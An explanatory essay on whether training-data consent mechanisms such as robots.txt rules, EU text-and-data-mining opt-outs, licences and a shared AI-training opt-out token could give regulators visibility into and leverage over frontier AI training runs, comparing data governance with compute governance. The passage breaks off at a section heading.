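# Training-data consent as a means of governing frontier AI development

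## What are data consent mechanisms, and what would governing AI through them mean?

A data consent mechanism is a rule or tool that lets the holder of rights in data permit, refuse or set terms for its use in training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The holder may be a novelist, a newspaper, a record label or a person whose messages a company stores. Some mechanisms are technical. Since the mid-1990s, website operators have published robots.txt files, which list the pages automated programs may fetch. Following them is voluntary unless a law requires it. Other mechanisms are legal, such as the right of authors in the European Union to refuse text and data mining, or commercial, such as a licence that an AI company buys from a publisher.

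Lawmakers and website owners built these mechanisms to protect creators, publishers and personal data. Some writers on AI policy now ask whether the mechanisms could also help oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers need enormous amounts of data to train such models. If other people have some control over that data, a regulator might use that control to find out what a developer is doing, and perhaps to influence it.

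### Where a frontier model's data comes from

A developer produces a model in a training run, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. Software feeds data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The run begins with pretraining, mostly on very large text collections, which gives the model its general command of language and facts. In post-training, the developer then shapes the model's behaviour with more targeted material: worked examples, human ratings of answers, tasks with checkable solutions, and synthetic data, which AI models generate.

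The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is the highest band on the official form, so the true totals could be far larger.

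Much of this text comes from the companies' own crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. OpenAI says its collection period runs from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but does not explain why it starts before the company was founded in 2015.

Both companies also use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that anyone can download. Common Crawl (2025) describes it as free, non-commercial and 18 years old. Its crawler, CCBot, makes a new pass over the web about once a month, and the November 2026 pass took in 2.2 billion pages. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that CCBot had never before visited nearly a quarter of the addresses in that month's crawl. Common Crawl matters so much for consent because one organisation makes the copy and any number of AI developers can train on it without visiting the original websites.

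Developers also buy material or obtain it privately. Anthropic reports commercial licences with rightsholders, private datasets from other, unnamed suppliers, and physical texts. OpenAI describes broad partnerships that may include access to unpublished archives, and says it does not pursue partnerships solely for data that is already public. A newspaper that anyone can read online therefore has less to sell than one with a closed archive. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) describes a paradox in which web data is abundant, yet access to proprietary data still gives developers an advantage.

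The remaining sources have little to do with authors and publishers. Both companies train on conversations with users, subject to users' settings. Both also generate synthetic data, and OpenAI uses GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models, to do so. OpenAI and its vendors also pay experienced professionals to create examples of office work. None of this requires a newspaper's permission, so a consent mechanism aimed at the web will affect pretraining more than post-training.

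### A scale from disclosure to opt-in

The mechanisms differ in how much control they give rights holders, and disclosure gives the least. It requires the developer to publish what it used but gives the rights holder no power to refuse. The training-data summary is a form of disclosure. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab, notes that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the duty to publish it since 2 August 2026. Disclosure can be much more detailed than a summary. The Open Data Institute (ODI) lists a dataset's size, its source, who created it and how, what the developer filtered out, the licence terms and any personal information. A provenance record documents where a dataset came from, under what terms and how it changed.

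Under an opt-out, using data is lawful unless the rightsholder refuses. The leading example is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Rightsholders can record refusals on each website or in an opt-out registry, a central database that developers are expected to check.

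With an individual licence, one rights holder and one developer agree on a price and terms, and the holder can limit the purpose or duration of use. With a collective licence, a collecting society licenses many holders' works together and distributes the fees among them, often through a blanket licence that covers its whole catalogue for one fee. The group can bargain harder than its members could alone, because a developer can do without one songwriter far more easily than without all of them. But each member may have less say over a particular use.

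Under an opt-in, silence counts as refusal and the developer must ask first. This is the normal position in copyright wherever no exception applies.

These mechanisms cannot be ranked cleanly, because opt-out and opt-in are defaults, while a licence is an agreement made under one default or the other. The default largely determines the price of a licence, because few developers will pay for what the law lets them take. This explains why the argument in Britain is so heated. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, of March 2026, considers a broad data-mining exception with an opt-out and a rule requiring licences for all AI development, among other options. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, only 3% of more than 10,000 respondents backed the opt-out. Ministers originally favoured it but now have no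 preferred option.

### Why an opt-out is thin consent

A French law treated silence as consent by allowing a collecting society, SOFIA, to authorise digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months of the book's entry in a database. Two authors challenged it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The copyright directive precludes national legislation authorising the digital reproduction* (2016), the court accepted that an author can consent implicitly, but only if told about the planned use and how to prevent it. France had no mechanism to ensure this, so an author's failure to object did not establish consent.

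Nobody contacts authors before crawling their work, so by that test their silence about AI training is not consent either. The TDM exception may still be lawful, because the court was dealing with a national scheme that EU legislation did not provide for, whereas the TDM exception is itself EU legislation. Strictly speaking, then, a developer who relies on Article 4 has the legislature's permission, which the author may withdraw, rather than the author's consent. Data protection law defines consent more strictly. Under Recital 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Deceptive Design reproduces in *GDPR Recital 32*, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent.

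Platform defaults often determine whether a website opts out of AI training. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out. The remaining sites have not necessarily consented, because most owners leave their settings alone. On platforms that switch the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners must switch it on themselves. Platform and hosting defaults account for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, a pattern Lawenda calls "delegated consent". An opt-out is therefore nearly as poor a guide to an author's wishes as the absence of one. The site lists came from Common Crawl and so leave out sites that block its crawler, but the opt-out rate was still only 4.30%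 in a random sample from the Slovak domain registry.

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) add practical objections in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*. An author cannot find and mark every copy of a work on the web. A refusal also has no effect on a model that has already trained on the work, and once developers train later models on synthetic data from that model, no one can trace the original author. The team considers opt-in to training insufficient because it is a single yes or no to every future use. They would prefer that systems check permission each time a user asks for an output.

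### Visibility and leverage

Governing AI through data consent mechanisms would mean using them for a different purpose, which can be described with terms from work on computer chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that control of chips can strengthen three capacities of government. Visibility means knowing who is building or using advanced AI, and what it can do. Allocation means steering resources so that some developers or projects move ahead faster than others. Enforcement means making developers follow the rules.

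The concepts of visibility and leverage are enough to analyse data as a means of governance. Visibility is what a regulator can learn about a training run. Leverage is a regulator's power to change, delay, stop or raise the cost of a run, which includes both allocation and enforcement. A mechanism can provide one without the other. Under a disclosure law, the AI Office may learn a good deal about a model but have no means of altering the run. A private licence may add millions to the cost of a run without the regulator ever seeing the contract.

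Data is harder to restrict than chips, since anyone can copy it almost for free. But governing data might fill a gap left by governing chips. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that compute is evidence that training occurred, but not of what data was used.

It is uncertain whether consent mechanisms can govern frontier AI development, because they were not designed to do so. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the stated goal of the EU summary is to make training data transparent so that people can exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) treats the oversight of powerful models as a new purpose for data rules, which had mostly dealt with harm to creators and consumers. The two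 purposes only partly overlap. A publisher wants to know whether its pages are in the dataset, while a safety regulator may care more about whether the dataset contains instructions for making pathogens, or how large the training run is and when it will end. Their interests can also conflict, because a publisher with a good licence earns money from more training, which a regulator may want to limit.

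A regulator who hoped to use one of these mechanisms would therefore need to ask three questions of it:

1. What does it reveal about a particular training run, as opposed to a developer's general habits?
2. What can it change about that run?
3. Can anyone outside the company check compliance?

The GPT-6 Astra summary shows how the answers can differ. It lists the kinds of source and a few broad size bands. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU, which was too late to affect the training run that produced the model. An outsider could not verify an entry from the document alone.

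### One article's route into a training set

Suppose a regional newspaper's website publishes an investigation into a polluted river. An opt-out could apply immediately if the site's robots.txt file disallows AI crawlers. The company that hosts the site may well have written that file, and the reporter may never have heard of it.

A refusal that names GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, does not apply to CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Of the sites in Lawenda's study that refuse AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also block CCBot. So the newspaper may have refused GPTBot and still find its article in the Common Crawl archive, which OpenAI downloads.

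Once Common Crawl has archived an article, a new line in robots.txt stops future visits but does not remove the stored copy. Twenty American publishers, including CNN and NBC, had opted out of the archive by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). In June, a second trade body demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and remove what it already held, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. Common Crawl says that it honours legitimate requests, and it publishes legal requests in a registry to inform users of the archive.

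A developer can still apply a website's opt-out after downloading the data. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply opt-out signals, including those addressed to its crawler, GPTBot, to domains in public web datasets where the signals are available. Anthropic describes such measures only for its own crawler, ClaudeBot.

The article can also enter training data by other routes. Another site may republish it under a permissive robots.txt file, or a reader may paste it into a chatbot with training switched on. The newspaper's own robots.txt file does not cover either copy. A licence or an opt-in rule could, because it applies to the work rather than to a web address, provided that someone can recognise the text. If the newspaper has licensed its archive, the developer may also receive the article under contract, with conditions on its use.

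Next the developer filters the collection, removes duplicates and mixes what is left into a training set. A provenance record made at this point could preserve the article's web address, the date of capture and the terms that applied. This is also the last point at which the article is easy to remove. Once training starts, its influence spreads across the model's parameters, and removing it would probably mean retraining the model.

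The developer publishes the summary after release. If it resembles OpenAI's, the newspaper will learn that the developer used Common Crawl and "region-specific portals", but not whether the river investigation was included. When the developer later uses the model to write synthetic training text for its successor, that text may also contain traces of the article, without its web address or author.

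## Why might control over data give a regulator a hold on training runs?

The case for governing frontier AI through data starts with a technical fact about models and ends with a legal power over the companies that build them:

1. Frontier models need very large amounts of data.
2. Some of that data has owners.
3. The owners can refuse to let a developer use it, or can set terms.
4. Refusals and terms leave records.
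5. A regulator that can read those records and punish violations has a hold on the training run.

All five have to be true of the same data and the same run, and the argument gets weaker as it goes along.

Developers' need for data is well established. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) review research on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Two studies found that as computation grows, the best model size and the best dataset size grow in equal proportion. A developer who buys more chips therefore needs more data to use them well. CEPA, a Washington think tank that opposes copyright limits on training, adds in *Copyright AI Just Wants to Learn Fair Enough* that a developer who loses large parts of the web cannot compensate by training longer on what is left. But this shows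 only that developers need data in bulk, and any one owner's data may be easy to replace.

Ownership is widespread too, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes something original. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, AI companies copied almost every published work without permission. They probably had no practical alternative, since nobody could have found and negotiated with millions of publishers and authors. The post criticises the lawsuits that followed but accepts that the material had owners. The premise that the material has owners holds less well for post-training data.

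An owner's refusal constrains a developer only if the law backs it and the developer cannot easily do without the work. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even publishers may have little bargaining power if the whole industry can forgo licences, and that better ways of valuing data would not fix this. By contrast, *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that Chinese law requires training data to come from lawful sources, so the developer has a duty whether or not an owner complains.

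Consent terms do not always produce records. A developer who buys an archive will have a contract, an invoice and a delivery log, but one who ignores refusals, or trains on pages whose owners did not reserve their rights, may keep no records unless a law requires it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the provenance of training data as the open question about Indian-language models, such as those from Sarvam and Krutrim.

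The last premise requires a regulator with real powers, which the EU now has. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from an American law firm, explains that the European Commission can request documents from providers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act's data duties as well as its safety duties, so a provider that publishes no training-data summary risks a fine on the same scale as one that neglects its safety obligations. But because the summary comes after the training run, the threat of a fine has more influence on the next run.

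### Frontier data governance

Hausenloy and colleagues make the most direct attempt to turn this reasoning into policy, in a paper presented at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They define "frontier data governance" as using data to give governments new capacities, particularly to monitor and reduce risks from frontier models as the models grow and acquire specific dangerous capabilities. They look for points of control along the whole supply chain: people who produce data, aggregators who collect it, vendors who sell it and developers who train on it.

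The paper surveys 15 mechanisms and develops five that its authors consider underexplored:

- Data producers plant canary tokens, distinctive strings that help them detect unauthorised use of their data.
- Developers filter malicious content out of pretraining and post-training datasets, by automated means where possible.
- Developers and vendors report their datasets to the authorities.
- Companies improve the security of their datasets and of the algorithms that generate data.
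- Vendors check who their customers are, as banks do.

Dataset reports and customer checks would mainly help a regulator see what developers are doing. Customer checks could do this early, because a developer has to buy data before training on it, and a large order from an unknown buyer might be the first sign of a new project. Filtering data gives a regulator influence over what a model learns, provided that someone outside the company can verify the filtering. Better data security makes it harder for a thief to train a competing model but gives the regulator little hold on the company that owns the data.

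None of the paper's five mechanisms depends on an owner's consent. Only canary tokens are a tool for people who hold rights in data, and they detect use without preventing it. A government could impose the other four in a country with no copyright law. The paper is therefore better evidence that data is a point of control than that consent mechanisms are the way to control it. Consent mechanisms could still help in minor ways, since a vendor who negotiates licences already knows who its customers are.

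Hausenloy and colleagues concede that data is awkward to govern. It is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use leaves just as much for everyone else. It is often non-excludable, because owners struggle to keep others from using what they have published. Anyone can copy it easily, and models can increasingly generate it. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that synthetic data may undermine the governance of both data and compute. They also see it as a possible governance tool, because developers could use it to reduce bias, reinforce desired values and train models against attacks. Developers would control that use, however, and outside data owners would have no say in it.

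### Data compared with computing power

The usual alternative is to govern compute, the computing power that a training run consumes. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make an input to AI governable, and score each input on them:

| Property | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low |

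Data and chips differ most in how easily a regulator can detect them. When Sastry's team wrote in early 2024, a leading cluster used tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. By contrast, ten trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Chips can be hard to monitor too. Some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and an inspector who finds one still does not know which models the company trains there.

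Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. An owner can also keep data private, but loses most of that control by publishing it. Society then relies on intellectual property, contracts and criminal law, which Sastry and colleagues describe as far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. Consent mechanisms are tools of the same kind and share their main weakness, which is that rules about information tend to bind only people who obey the law.

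Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. They can count tokens too, but the total depends on how the model splits text into tokens, and Gupta and colleagues point out that researchers have not settled what counts as one data point. A report that gave only the total would also not distinguish a trillion tokens of forum chatter from a trillion tokens of virology papers.

Chip supply is extremely concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces. Data comes from everyone who writes, draws or talks online, so it scores low on concentration. But data collection is more concentrated than authorship. Common Crawl supplies many developers, and a few hosting platforms decide whether thousands of websites opt out. A regulator looking for a narrow point in the data supply would do better to approach these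 organisations than individual authors.

*The Conscience Fallacy* recommends using both kinds of rule. Data is hard to police, but using it at training scale takes enough compute for a government to detect. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large runs could become hard to detect within a decade if developers learn to spread training across many sites.

### What a compute threshold already triggers

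The EU's AI Act already uses compute to alert the regulator. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any with high-impact capabilities. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

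According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, this duty can arise before training finishes or even starts. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A provider that objects to a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category.

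A notification mostly makes a training run visible to the Commission. It brings the model under the AI Act's safety duties but does not stop the run. No comparable rule requires a developer to tell the Commission that it has assembled a dataset of a certain size. Data does enter the process through the Act's Annex XIII, which includes dataset size and quality among the criteria for designating a model. However, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had postponed work on these criteria.

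The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also becoming less useful for singling out frontier models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* counts 33 publicly disclosed models that probably reached it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A regulator can raise the threshold as the industry grows, but a more basic objection is that training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

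### The data-centred critique of model rules

Gupta and colleagues make that objection. They compared seven influential papers and policy documents and found compute thresholds of 10^25 FLOPs in some and 10^26 in others, and size limits of one billion or ten billion parameters. None of the models they examined in 2024 reached the US threshold of 10^26, although developers of such models had already acknowledged harmful uses. GPT-4, for example, was estimated at 2.2 × 10^25.

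They also collected published results in which small models beat large ones. In image segmentation, a model divides a picture into regions that each show one object. Google's PaliGemma, with about 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4 out of 100 on a standard segmentation test, while UniLSeg, with about 170 million, scored 81.7. On ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, researchers raised the best accuracy among comparable models from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while cutting computation by 42%. The 42% figure measures the computation used to process one image, so it is only indirect evidence about how much computation training takes.

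The evidence supports the claim that a small model with the right data can outperform a big one at a particular task, but not that small models match frontier models in general. If the task is dangerous, a compute threshold will miss the small model. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and list specialised low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of their own approach. But acting on this concern would shift regulators' attention from the frontier to small developers, who are numerous and hard to see.

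Gupta and colleagues focus their recommendations mostly on data rather than compute. Regulators could enforce the laws that already cover personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents, which would keep such material out of a model before anyone spends money on training. Developers would filter their datasets and attach provenance records, and a standard scheme would rank the riskiest kinds of information. They are also developing a test based on the idea that a model must first be large enough to answer fluently, and after that depends mainly on data to answer correctly. Plotting fluency against correctness for a risky task might show a developer whether to shrink the model or remove part of its training data.

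Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that filtering has limits. They distinguish retrieval, in which a model reproduces something from its data, from derivation, in which it combines harmless pieces into something new. Removing a list of credit card numbers prevents a model from reciting them, but no filter will remove everything a capable model might use to work out how to make a weapon if ordinary physics and chemistry textbooks are enough. Users can also supply dangerous material after training, in a prompt or a connected database. Gupta and colleagues add that their argument assumes powerful models must memorise information, and would need revisiting if models learned to generalise from very little data.

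These proposals do not depend on consent. A developer would have to exclude a dangerous dataset even if every contributor had agreed to its use, and could keep a harmless one that someone had refused to license, unless copyright law prevented it.

### Data strikes and data leverage

Data holders might also pressure developers directly by acting together. The computer scientist Nicholas Vincent and colleagues developed this idea in *Data Leverage* (2020). Technology companies depend on data the public produces, so the public can bargain with it. In a data strike, people withhold data by leaving a service, using it less or turning on privacy tools. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they prefer.

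A strike that only cuts off new data leaves the company with models that have already learned from the old data. *Data Leverage* acknowledges that the strike's effectiveness therefore depends on rules that force companies to retrain or delete their models regularly. It also depends on how many people take part. A model's performance generally improves more slowly as its dataset grows, so if 1% of contributors withdrew from a very large dataset, the developer might not notice. Vincent's team suggests that organisers study these learning curves to estimate how many people they need.

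Recruiting that many people is difficult because a strike that wins better terms for all writers also benefits those who never joined, so each writer has an incentive to leave the effort to others. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes how research on data leverage grew into the study of "algorithmic collective action", in which users coordinate their behaviour to steer a model towards a shared goal. Researchers in that field have met the same free-riding problem, and have found that success depends partly on the learning algorithm the company uses.

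*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* compares data holders to workers who won their rights through decades of organising, and suggests that tools for tracing a model's output back to its sources could support similar campaigns. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Vincent and others propose that people who produce information bargain as a group to keep AI companies from accumulating too much power.

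A regulator could add to the strikers' leverage in a data strike by ordering a company to delete or retrain a model, but the strikers would decide what to demand and when to settle. Striking workers usually want better terms, and few want the factory to close. If writers behave the same way, a successful data strike will end in a contract, and the training run will go ahead with their work included.

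### Slowing AI by restricting its data

Few people have argued in print for using copyright to slow frontier AI, and those who have do not rely on it heavily. PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a global halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, recommends banning training on copyrighted material, partly because this "slows down progress towards superintelligence". It lists the ban among "other measures", after a treaty, an international agency and a ceiling on training compute. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI Policy Proposals* (2023) includes the same ban, citing both authors' rights and the safety benefits of slower progress. The ban is the last of its 15 proposals, and the first is a cap on training runs at about the level of GPT-4.

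Elsewhere the idea appears mainly in online discussion. On LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risks, the question *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* suggested paying for artists' lawsuits against OpenAI, as the investor Peter Thiel financed a case against the media company Gawker. Most replies were sceptical. Some argued that licensing would push development abroad and favour giant companies that can afford it. Another person replied that anyone who wants to ban such models should campaign for that openly.

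One commenter suggested that data restrictions might change the kind of AI developers build. Models that learn by predicting text need enormous amounts of human writing, while agents that learn by trial and error, which the commenter considered more dangerous, need much less. Developers now combine the two methods, so a shortage of licensed text would give them a reason to rely more on trial and error.

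People who want to prevent an AI slowdown are more likely to believe that copyright could cause one. The Volokh Conspiracy post warns that litigation could easily make the United States lose its race with China, and Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes copyright suits as an existential threat to leading American laboratories. These writers have some reason to overstate the effect, since fear of falling behind China strengthens the case for looser copyright rules. A commenter on another LessWrong question, *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines*, thought the suits might speed AI up very slightly by making simulated data a higher priority.

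Even if the restrictions worked, they would be a poor way to limit dangerous capabilities, because copyright governs permission and payment. It protects a romance novel for decades, while a technical report on dangerous pathogens by American government scientists may be in the public domain from the start. A developer that pays for licences can lawfully train the same model on the same data, with the same dangerous capabilities. The expense would also fall hardest on small companies and universities. In Harvard Magazine's *Is Copyright Law the Wrong Weapon Against AI?*, a Harvard copyright scholar who thinks most generative AI is bad for society still concludes that "copyright law is not the right way to regulate it".

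A supporter could reply that a delay gives safety researchers more time whatever the motive, and that authors already have the laws, lawyers and public sympathy that a campaign for an AI pause would still need. The political point is fair, but the delay lasts only as long as data owners hold out, and most of them have more to gain from a settlement.

Proposals motivated by AI's dangers usually regulate capability rather than training data. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when developers in a given country may build AI above a specified level of capability. Such a rule would apply equally to a model whose developer had licensed all of its training data.

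## How can a website or an author refuse AI training?

A website owner can refuse AI training by adding a few lines to a text file. An author whose work appears on someone else's site usually cannot edit that file, so they need a signal attached to the work itself. Four large developers have now agreed on a common way for websites to refuse, but there is no such agreement among developers for individual works.

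### Groups and rules in robots.txt

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with a User-Agent line that names a crawler, followed by Allow and Disallow rules for paths on the site. This short file has two groups:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-Agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The single slash stands for the whole site, so GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, should fetch nothing. The asterisk is a wildcard for every crawler that has no group of its own, and these may fetch everything except the drafts folder. According to *Content Usage Preferences* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, a crawler first looks for groups that match its name and uses the wildcard group only if it finds none. So if the first group disallowed only `/archive/`, GPTBot could fetch the drafts folder that every other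 crawler has to avoid.

When two robots.txt rules cover the same page, the rule with the longer path applies. An owner can therefore block crawlers from a whole site with `Disallow: /` and still let them into one folder with an Allow rule for that folder. Each subdomain needs its own robots.txt file.

Changes to a site's AI preferences do not take effect at once. Under *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), a crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, and a new preference applies to a page only after the crawler has fetched both the new file and the page again. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites figures from ScalePost, which tracked crawlers on more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in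 30 days, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. That is still an average of close to 1,000 requests per property per day, which is plenty for a file that rarely changes. These figures do not show whether the crawlers obeyed the file.

### Why a rule for every crawler became unmanageable

Naming crawlers individually worked well enough when a site dealt with a handful of search engines, but AI companies now run several crawlers each. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build a search index and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when someone asks about it. Anthropic divides its crawlers in the same way. Apple and Google have added names that let a site refuse a particular use of its data but don't belong to a separate crawler. Google-Extended, for example, lets a site refuse training for Google's Gemini models while staying in Google Search.

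specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* recommends a file for sites that want to appear in search results and AI answers but stay out of training. It has 12 groups: five refuse training, six admit search and retrieval crawlers by name, and a wildcard admits everyone else. About 13% of 669,000 websites in a September 2026 sample had adopted rules for AI crawlers, a figure that probably includes sites that name a crawler in order to let it in.

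Some companies used a different method. In *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, Microsoft Bing told site owners to put NOCACHE or NOARCHIVE tags, search-engine controls that Microsoft reused for AI, on individual pages. An owner who had blocked every AI crawler in robots.txt could still have missed Microsoft's method.

Keeping such a list up to date is tedious, and it will always have gaps. A new crawler falls under the wildcard, which owners who depend on search traffic have to leave open, so it can collect the site until the owner learns its name. *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting at which developers, publishers and engineers discussed the problem. One participant remarked that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". Publishers had to consult each company about its opt-out method and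 then watch for new companies and changes of policy.

### One name for every developer

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may send to the IETF) proposing one name that every developer could recognise. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support the same day. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the draft's example:

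```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

No crawler goes by this name, which Kelley calls a "policy token". The second line refuses training on the whole site and the third permits it on the press kit. The draft adds no new commands to robots.txt and keeps its rules for matching paths. This makes it easier to adopt, because Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

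A site without this group has expressed no preference, which was true of every robots.txt file on the web the day the draft appeared. Owners who had blocked GPTBot and ClaudeBot by name for years had not refused training under the new scheme, though their old rules still applied to those crawlers. "No preference" is formally neutral between permission and refusal, but in practice developers decide how to treat it, and they will presumably train wherever the law allows. According to Abu-Fadel, Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out.

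A wildcard group does not count either. If the token matched wildcards, an owner who wrote `User-Agent: *` and `Allow: /` ten years ago to attract search traffic would now be consenting to AI training, and an owner who used a wildcard to keep crawlers out would be refusing it, without either having intended to. The draft avoids both mistakes, but as a result a site can block every crawler with a wildcard and still not have refused training.

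The signal governs what a developer does with a page after fetching it, so a training crawler that complies with the signal will still request the page. The signal covers use rather than access because one visit often serves several products. A search company may use the same copy of a page for its index and its AI models, so a publisher that blocks the visit to avoid training also loses its place in the index. If the publisher instead states a preference about use, the company can keep the page for search and leave it out of the training set.

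But compliance becomes harder to check. A website's server log records each visit, so the owner can see whether a crawler fetched a page that robots.txt disallowed. The owner has no similar record of how the company used the page afterward. Regulators can also see less under the new signal than under the old crawling rules, unless developers have to document how they applied the signal.

A preference about use could still apply to pages that a developer downloads from Common Crawl, which keeps the robots.txt files it fetches. However, none of the four companies has promised to apply the new signal to those pages. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, told Digiday that the token was "window dressing" because the companies had not promised to avoid third-party scrapers or sources such as Common Crawl. He still thought it worth having as one more control.

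### What the four companies promised

All four commitments are voluntary, and they differ in date and scope:

| Company | Start | Treatment of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Work has begun; no completion date | Will honour it for training |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Will honour it alongside existing GPTBot rules |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Will honour it for training, with a separate setting for AI answers |
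| Google | Early 2027 | Will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended |

Google's version has the largest side effect. Google-Extended also covers grounding, in which a system retrieves web pages to answer a question. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that a site's shared refusal will count as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site's file names Google-Extended. A newspaper that opts out of training with the shared group will therefore also disappear from grounded answers in Google's Gemini apps, though not from Google Search. To avoid this, it must add a rule allowing Google-Extended, and Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training while keeping grounding.

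*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) describes separate Microsoft settings for AI training and AI search grounding. A limited option allows a page in Microsoft's own AI products but not in the grounding services the company sells to other businesses. Website owners can also set the training preference for a single page, which overrides robots.txt for that page.

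From 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating its old NoArchive and NoCache tags as refusals of training or grounding, so owners who do nothing will lose that protection. Sasson also points out that once Microsoft finds one of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's other pages. An owner who converts a few pages as a trial will therefore leave the rest unprotected.

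OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says that the company's current crawler controls will continue to apply. It does not explain what happens if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the shared group, or the reverse. An owner's safest course is to set the same preference in both places.

Meta has not committed to the signal, although a spokesperson said it supports publishers' ability to express preferences. None of the four companies that have committed is Chinese. The signal therefore covers many of the most capable models, but a publisher that wants to refuse everyone still needs the long list of crawler names.

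### The slower route through the IETF

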